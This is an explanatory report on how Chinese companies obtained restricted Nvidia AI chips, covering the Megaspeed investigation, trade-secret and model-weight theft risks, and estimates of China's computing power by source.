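Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its head, Alice Huang, was little known in the industry. Even so, Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Megaspeed put chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres and rented them out by remote access to customers, many of them Chinese.

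Bloomberg added up Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including 136,000 processors, according to a summary on Crypto News Navigator. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had accounted to the US authorities for about 50,000 fewer processors than Megaspeed's shipments contained, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026).

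Smuggling could explain the shortfall, but the two figures may also refer to different dates, or the count may have missed a site. Chips can also sit in a warehouse for months while a data centre waits for power. When a US official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. This worried US officials because boxed equipment is easy to ship elsewhere after inspectors leave. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

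Nvidia said it had found no diversion. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes serial numbers that outsiders can check, the census could settle most of the argument about the 50,000. A total alone would be much weaker evidence, because Megaspeed is paying the firm.

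Megaspeed's ownership also matters, because if a Chinese company controlled it, the 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries could have made its imports illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia maintained that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, wording too weak to establish a breach.

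### Alibaba and the data centre in Johor

Three people told the New York Times that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer. The newspaper reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia hardware for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, five people described the arrangement, and the intelligence firm Infrawatch found systems bearing Alibaba's name on the site's network. Alibaba would promise to be a customer, and a company such as Megaspeed would use that promise to raise money for the chips. Data then travelled by cable through Singapore to China.

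YTL called the allegation that its data centres had helped divert chips "speculative and unsubstantiated", and said it supplied only space, electricity, cooling and connections. This doesn't really contradict the newspaper's account of who ran the chips, since a landlord can provide all of that without operating the computers.

Internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters list 110 contracts, deposits, loans and other items from 2024 and 2025, adding up to about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total is a poor measure of how much business Megaspeed did, and less useful than the individual entries, because some items overlap and others amend earlier ones.

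Two of them, from March 2025, record refundable deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Apex was to deposit $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, or about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems from an American supplier at $3.2 million each, plus about $500,000 per system for further components. At those prices, Apex's deposits would cover most of the cost of the hardware, so Alibaba seems to have been paying for machines that Megaspeed was to own.

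The quantities match as well:

| Speedmatrix's order | Megaspeed's agreement to supply computing | The match |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 systems, $804 million | 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity, $1.1 billion | 249 racks at 180 petaflops each make exactly 44,820 |
| 2,248 H200 servers, $547 million | 2,248 computing modules, $445 million | The same number of units |

A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 180 petaflops is the 16-bit speed of a GB300 rack with 72 chips. Reuters lists both agreements among Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed. The numbers are unlikely to match by accident, so Speedmatrix probably placed these orders to serve Alibaba. The 249 racks alone would contain nearly 18,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to more than 40,000 H100s.

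Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether the companies had any export licences they needed. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* notes that the records also do not show any hardware reaching China. The records fit the rental business better than smuggling, because Alibaba would hardly sign a supply agreement running to March 2028 for racks that Megaspeed meant to sell to somebody else. If these agreements went ahead, they gave Alibaba remote access to a large amount of computing power without needing to smuggle hardware.

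Corporate filings confirm part of the financial link. Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024, and the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The short-seller Culper Research had pointed out the connection in May, when it stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price. That interest matters less on this point because anyone can check the filings. But the filings don't prove Culper's wider claim that Alibaba may have channelled billions through Apex to buy the chips. The Reuters records support that claim, as does a person who told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, as reported in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The person also said that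 such prepayments are common in the industry.

### The Shanghai site

The best evidence of restricted chips in China among companies around Megaspeed comes from loan documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg found filings in which Shanghai Shuoyao had put up a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made it, and that the model name matched a GB300 rack. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had declared a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s at the same site.

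A GB300 rack evidently reached Shanghai, though nobody has explained how. These racks can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said such systems were too big to smuggle.

The site has several links to Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. Alice Huang has ties to companies that invested in the project. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the site and presented it as Megaspeed's own largest data centre, without saying which country it was in. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan also received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs papers described the goods as storage chassis, but the product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, about the price of a server with eight Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment held about 40 units.

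Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to the site. The quantity is also small compared with the missing 50,000. A GB300 rack has 72 chips, and 32 standard H200 servers have 256. Lenders describe only the equipment that secures their loans, so the site may hold much more, but nobody has published evidence that it does.

### Nvidia and the investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Both departments confirmed the investigation on 16 November 2026 and promised to pursue any criminal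 conduct that "may have occurred".

The "no sell" list did not stop the shipments. Bloomberg found $787 million worth of later Nvidia imports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times reported that large shipments had continued to reach Speedmatrix for eight months, either through third parties or directly from Nvidia. Third-party sales are quite possible, since Nvidia rarely sells these systems directly to users. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia argued that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship the equipment. If so, officials let hardware go to a company they were investigating; if not, Nvidia had either lost control of where its products went or ignored its own list.

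The handling of the case also drew criticism. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel wrote to Commerce investigators asking for a meeting and saying Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had allowed the contact. This alarmed some investigators, who had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request and handed over the case, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*, which summarises the New York Times. The newspaper did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision. Nvidia said it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance.

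In November 2026, newspapers reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that US officials suspected her of spying for Beijing. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The reported affair would matter to the chip case only if it made Nvidia less careful about a big customer or gave her information about Nvidia's plans, and no public evidence shows either. China calls the spying claims groundless, and Reuters could not verify them. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

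On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but did not claim that any diversion had occurred. Officials can list a company on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing still had a commercial effect within ten days, when the data centre operator DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

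### Chips in Chinese records

Buyers inside China also leave records, partly because buying these chips breaks no Chinese law. Tax invoices obtained by Bloomberg show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that all the chips they could have contained were under export controls at the time. The source of the servers is unknown, and some might have come through the alleged Supermicro scheme, so adding the two cases together could count the same servers twice.

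C4ADS searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were small parts of much larger contracts. Separately, trade data showed 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

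Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, far too few to train a frontier model. But most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and a weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips. The findings therefore matter more for the controls' original military purpose than for the race between OpenAI and DeepSeek. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

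The White House has claimed that Moonshot, one of the leading developers, obtained restricted chips through Thailand. If true, this is more relevant to the gap between American and Chinese models than most of the court cases, which usually don't name the final users. But officials don't have to prove a public statement in court, and this administration has its own chip policy to defend. It also matters whether the chips went on to China, which would be smuggling, or whether Moonshot only rented them in Thailand. Megaspeed's records list 85 GB200 racks planned for Bangkok, but that is not evidence that Moonshot used them.

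Comparing these cases requires converting their dollar values into numbers of chips. Megaspeed's records list H100 and H200 servers at about $244,000 each, or roughly $30,000 per chip, since a standard server holds eight. The Chinese universities paid about the same.

| Case | Approximate number of chips | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | More than 7,000 | Plea agreement, but includes attempted exports |
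| Supermicro, three weeks in spring 2025 | 17,000 | Indictment |
| Supermicro, all sales to the Southeast Asian company | 82,000 | Upper limit, since prosecutors have not put a number on the share sent to China |
| Californian arrested in autumn 2026 | 10,000 | Accusation |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 | Unexplained difference between two counts |
| Sharetronic | 2,500 | Tax invoices, source unknown |
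| C4ADS, diverted shipments | 440 | Trade data |
| C4ADS, universities | 56 | Procurement records |

These are rough numbers. Prosecutors did not specify in the indictment which chips the Supermicro servers held, and the count would be lower if they were the more expensive Blackwell models. The three cases in which prosecutors gave a value for the smuggled goods total about 34,000 chips. A developer with even the 7,000 chips from Hsu's case, all in one place with fast connections, could complete the training run described in the background section in less than a month. But smugglers sell to whoever pays, so the chips probably ended up scattered among many buyers.

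### Stolen trade secrets

In the leading case of stolen AI secrets, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

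Ding's conviction is stronger evidence than anything in the Megaspeed affair, because a jury heard both sides. To convict him of economic espionage rather than ordinary theft, the jury also had to find that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. His lawyers argued that Google had guarded the documents too loosely for them to count as secrets. Ding kept copying files for about a year, which suggests that Google's defences against its own staff were poor at the time.

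The documents Ding took described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They did not contain the weights of a frontier model. A Chinese company could learn a lot about running large clusters from such documents, but it would struggle to copy the chips because US rules restrict its access to the factories that could make them. The case has not tied any leading Chinese model to Google's secrets.

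Later disputes at AI developers have often involved American rivals. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. Engineers often move between these companies and take the methods they know with them. Much of this is legal, which makes theft hard to prove from the outside. If a Chinese developer adopts a method that OpenAI uses, someone may have stolen it, an employee may have changed jobs, or two teams may have had the same idea independently.

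### Stolen weights

Model weights would be much more valuable to steal. No American developer has publicly confirmed that China or anyone else has stolen the weights of one of its closed frontier models. In a lesser breach in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, the New York Times reported the following year. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Those two leaks became known because the leakers published the files. A spy service would keep stolen weights secret, and the victim might never notice the theft.

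Test results offer a little evidence about whether Chinese developers have stolen leading models. If a developer had released a stolen model under its own name, the gap in test scores would have nearly closed for a while, but Chinese models have remained some months behind. This makes it unlikely that a company has openly sold a recently stolen frontier model. It doesn't rule out a government using one in secret, or a developer using one to help train its own.

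A thief with the weights could run the model immediately. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits into the memory of a single server with eight H200s. Serving millions of users would still take thousands of chips, so a country short of compute would gain less from the theft than one with plenty. The thief could also train the model further and remove its safeguards. The stolen model would be an excellent teacher for distillation, because the thief could read its full probabilities for every token and the developer would have no account to close.

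Stolen weights would not include the training data, the code or the failed experiments that taught the developer what works. The thief could build on the stolen model but would have to work out how to make the next one. The stolen model would also lose value quickly. A model that was the world's best when stolen would, a year later, be further behind the frontier than Chinese models usually are, so a rival relying on theft alone would have to keep stealing to stay level.

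How well developers could resist such a theft depends mostly on who is trying. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with modest resources |
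| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A developer at SL3 would keep its weights on a few tightly controlled systems and give few employees access to them. The higher levels require more extreme steps, such as physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND judged in its report that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

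Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of its "AI Safety Level 3" protections gives an idea of how secure a leading developer was. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. At one gigabyte per second, copying the 1,000-gigabyte file above would take 17 minutes. At ten megabytes per second, it would take more than a day, giving defenders time to notice. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which puts it nearer to SL3 than to SL4. Companies like to sound secure, so this admission is more believable than the rest of the announcement. Other developers may be better or worse, and outsiders can't easily check.

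China's best hackers therefore had a realistic chance of stealing a frontier model in 2025, if they made it a priority. This assessment of American defences is not evidence that a theft has happened, though some people cite it as such.

### Schemes that nobody noticed

All these cases came to light because somebody made a mistake, an inspector grew suspicious or a journalist found the right file. Prosecutors also tend to bring cases involving people or goods they can reach. A Texan who ships servers out of the United States is much easier to catch than a trader who buys them in Malaysia and flies them to Shenzhen, so American court files may be a poor guide to the trade as a whole.

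The cases show which methods smugglers have used, and the proven ones set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, but they can't establish the total because nobody knows what share of smuggling prosecutors catch. If they catch half, the total is about double what they have found, and if they catch one in 20, it is about 20 times as much. A rise in arrests doesn't help much, because it could reflect more smuggling or just more agents. Analysts who estimate the total have to rely on indirect evidence such as sales figures, prices and surveys of resellers.

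## Estimates of China's computing power and where it comes from

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the compute available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of all the AI chips in the world. This compute comes from legal imports, smuggling, Chinese factories and rental abroad. Smuggled chips make up between a sixth and a third of the total, depending on the estimate and on whether rented chips count as China's.

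### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the compute inside China, and the upper figure would be most of it.

Smugglers take each chip out of legal trade and then sell it to a buyer in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and estimated the volume at each. If both estimates were perfect, they would be equal.

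Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case and Megaspeed's missing chips make up almost 90% of that. The list leaves out shipments known to have failed, so it includes only 1,776 of the 7,000 or more chips in the Hsu case.

Epoch AI then made two corrections. It lowered the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For this correction, it assumed that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers got there, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also raised the figure to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

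The calculation below is a simplified version of Epoch AI's. It assumes that half of the alleged compute, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, reached China, and divides that figure by the share of smuggling detected. The last column excludes Megaspeed, because its missing chips might be in a Malaysian warehouse rather than in China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Total without Megaspeed |
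|---|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 | 107,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 | 342,000 |
| 10% | 1,410,000 | 855,000 |

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, across which the estimate varies eightfold, though one of its footnotes gives the top of the range as 60%. It was guided by detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects the rate for chips to be higher than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes his earlier deals. This reasoning is sensible but relies on analogy with other crimes. A rate of 25% would also mean that three times as much smuggling is undetected as detected, which would require more schemes as big as Supermicro's or a very large number of small ones.

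The resale estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers that year and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that the rest go straight to users who arrange their own imports.

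A rough calculation uses the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, which are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 for 2024. Epoch AI's full model gives 169,000 for that year, partly because it combines this result with the diversion estimate. For 2025, Epoch AI used a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers because reporters published fewer counts. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was banned and one dealer reportedly moved almost $400 million worth of chips.

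Instead of using these midpoints, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results. The interval therefore reflects the analysts' judgement about the inputs, unlike a pollster's margin of error, which comes from random sampling.

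The estimate based on diversion has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the one based on resale has a median of 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI averaged the two, giving more weight to diversion. Both sets of results have a long tail of very high totals, which raises the median of the averages to 660,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a low draw from one method is often paired with a higher draw from the other. The combined lower end of 290,000 is well above that of either method alone. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but both draw on much of the same press reporting, and five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. The combined lower end is therefore less certain than it appears, and so is Epoch AI's statement that the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000.

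### How much the other estimates confirm it

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The CNAS model assumes that some smugglers are shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and others are cloud companies set up as fronts that order large volumes directly and ship part of them on.

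CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings for complete servers that mentioned stock, the average was around 1,200 chips. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. However, sellers can advertise chips they only hope to get, and several sellers can advertise the same chips. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

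ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The total combines CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 with ChinaTalk's own estimate of 312,000 for 2025.

Three estimates of the same order of magnitude look reassuring, but they share too much to confirm one another:

- ChinaTalk made no estimate of its own for 2024 and simply took CNAS's.
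- Epoch AI took its main assumptions about sellers from CNAS, so its resale result for 2024 was likely to land near CNAS's.
- ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Supermicro indictment and on a Financial Times report that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of chips during the H20 ban.
- Epoch AI thanked the CNAS and ChinaTalk analysts for their comments on its work.

The Supermicro case shows how much one shared source can affect the estimates. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 before news of the case and 312,000 afterwards, although the actual trade had not changed.

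Some of the difference between the totals comes from how chips are converted into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, whereas Epoch AI thinks CNAS's mix included many older, weaker A100s and was worth just 103,000 H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The two totals are closer when counted in chips, at 466,000 and 378,000.

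The intervals are not comparable either. ChinaTalk added the low figures for the two years to get the bottom of its range and the high figures to get the top, which treats smuggling as either extremely low in both years or extremely high in both. This makes its range too wide, while Epoch AI's averaging probably makes its range too narrow.

CNAS and ChinaTalk both want stricter enforcement, which a high estimate would support, and CNAS used its estimate to argue for a 64% increase in BIS's budget. But both published their code, so a sceptic can change the assumptions and see how the estimates change. A reasonable reading of all three estimates is that smugglers brought several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most of them in that year.

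### Legal imports and the missing H200s

Legal purchases are the easiest part to count, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that comes from 1.5 million H20s and a quarter from H800s. Most of the rest comes from A100s bought before the controls, A800s, and AMD's counterpart to the H20.

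That list covers only data-centre chips. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips for AI in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, which summarises a Financial Times report. These chips are poorly suited to training large models, but they can handle simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before another chip generates the answer.

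The main uncertainty is how many H200 chips have reached China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that the United States has approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips. If those were all H200s and all arrived, they would almost triple China's legal imports. As of August 2026, TrendForce (2026), a market research firm that checks with suppliers, still considered successful shipments into China "highly uncertain".

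Beijing is now a bigger obstacle than Washington to Chinese companies importing the H200. It has in effect blocked imports of the chip to push companies towards domestic alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The article also cites reports of a large stockpile in Hong Kong, which officials could let into the mainland if the shortage gets worse. But Beijing officially exempted ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent from the block in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, both develop AI models.

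Beijing's choice suggests that the government doesn't think Chinese developers need every chip they can get. Or it may think they do, but have decided that a domestic chip industry is worth a few years of slower AI progress.

### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chip designers had supplied computing power equal to about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the total. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, which together equal only about 70,000 H100s.

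These figures are based on specifications, and ChinaTalk notes that nobody has independently tested how close Huawei's chips and software come to them in a large cluster. The computing power is also not entirely domestic, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made some of the silicon for Huawei's chips. US officials have investigated TSMC's role. Part of this computing power therefore got past the export controls, as smuggled Nvidia chips did.

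China is shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of any other part of an AI chip. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, forecasts that China will have plenty of processor silicon. It says the state-backed Chinese foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of processor pieces a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. China's leading memory producer, CXMT, has begun to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times article on the new controls.

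Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, that figure could stay at around 1% through 2028. This implies that most of Huawei's current output depends on foreign memory and explains why the United States extended its controls to memory in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei would not be competitive with Nvidia even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply.

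Chinese production is still growing quickly. It doubled in 2026 to an expected 3.5 million chips, while demand exceeds five million, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If those chips were as powerful as the average chip on ChinaTalk's list, they would equal about 1.3 million H100s, more than China's total output up to then. American production is growing even faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put China's output at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. IFP has long opposed selling the H200 to China, so it has reason to stress how weak China's own chips are, but Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion.

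Jensen Huang has argued that this weakness matters little. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him describing AI as a parallel computing problem and asking why China couldn't just use four or ten times as many chips. China can do this up to a point, and Huawei does link very large numbers of Ascends together. But if each chip carries the same amount of high-bandwidth memory, ten times as many chips need ten times as much of it, and China can't make enough. More chips also have to exchange more data, so each spends more time waiting. Huang was trying to sell chips to China when he made this argument, so he presumably expected Chinese customers to want better ones.

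IFP expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, counting older, smuggled and rented chips. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, but that figure covers only new chips sold in the country, at a time when the US and Chinese governments are both blocking sales of foreign chips.

### Chips rented abroad

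Remote access may be the largest source, and it is the hardest to measure. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated it at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up the known clusters in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty was the size of the cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor.

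King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. These companies hold about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. Subtracting the chips that leading American developers use, and others that aren't for rent, leaves nine million that Chinese customers could conceivably be renting. Journalists have reported rentals of only 670,000. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower one. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but she is not aware of any that tell the public or the US government how much Chinese customers rent.

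Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, almost certainly does not prevent Chinese developers from using the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk's April article argued that it probably did, and a reader corrected this in a comment. The chips exchange results with one another during training, but they are all in the same building in Johor. Only the training data, the engineers' commands and the finished weights have to cross the sea, and a delay of a fraction of a second does not matter for these. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment finds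 that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

By November, ChinaTalk had changed its mind about the usefulness of rented chips. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's total but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, or some 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips tend to be newer and to be in bigger clusters than domestic ones. The estimated share of the total had been more than a third in April. It fell because ChinaTalk had built a new model and the other sources had grown as well, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

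Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a similar estimate from IFP, that remote access would account for a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. IFP made that forecast before the new licence requirements for rentals took effect in November 2026, and those requirements are meant to prevent the growth it predicted for 2027.

ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted to own chips abroad. They applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese companies used in other countries. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

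### The total, and the American total

ChinaTalk's April figures are the most complete account by source. The last column gives other estimates, some of them for later dates.

| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H200 deliveries since then unknown |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
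| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Perhaps 1.3 million more in 2026 |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million; ChinaTalk, November: 1.2 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | IFP, late 2026: 4.6 million |

IFP's total is higher mostly because it is for a later date, and China gained a lot of compute during 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the IFP study, gives the total. According to the Hindustan Times article on the new controls, IFP attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, which would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

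It is not clear which row some of the chips belong in. For example, if Megaspeed's missing chips are actually in Malaysia, they belong under remote access, and moving them there would not change the total.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checked ChinaTalk's total by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. It also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end, so neither estimate was copied from the other. But a match this close is partly luck, because the second writer admitted to a lot of guesswork. He also had to assume how much of a chip's capacity companies really use, and halving that figure doubles the number of chips needed.

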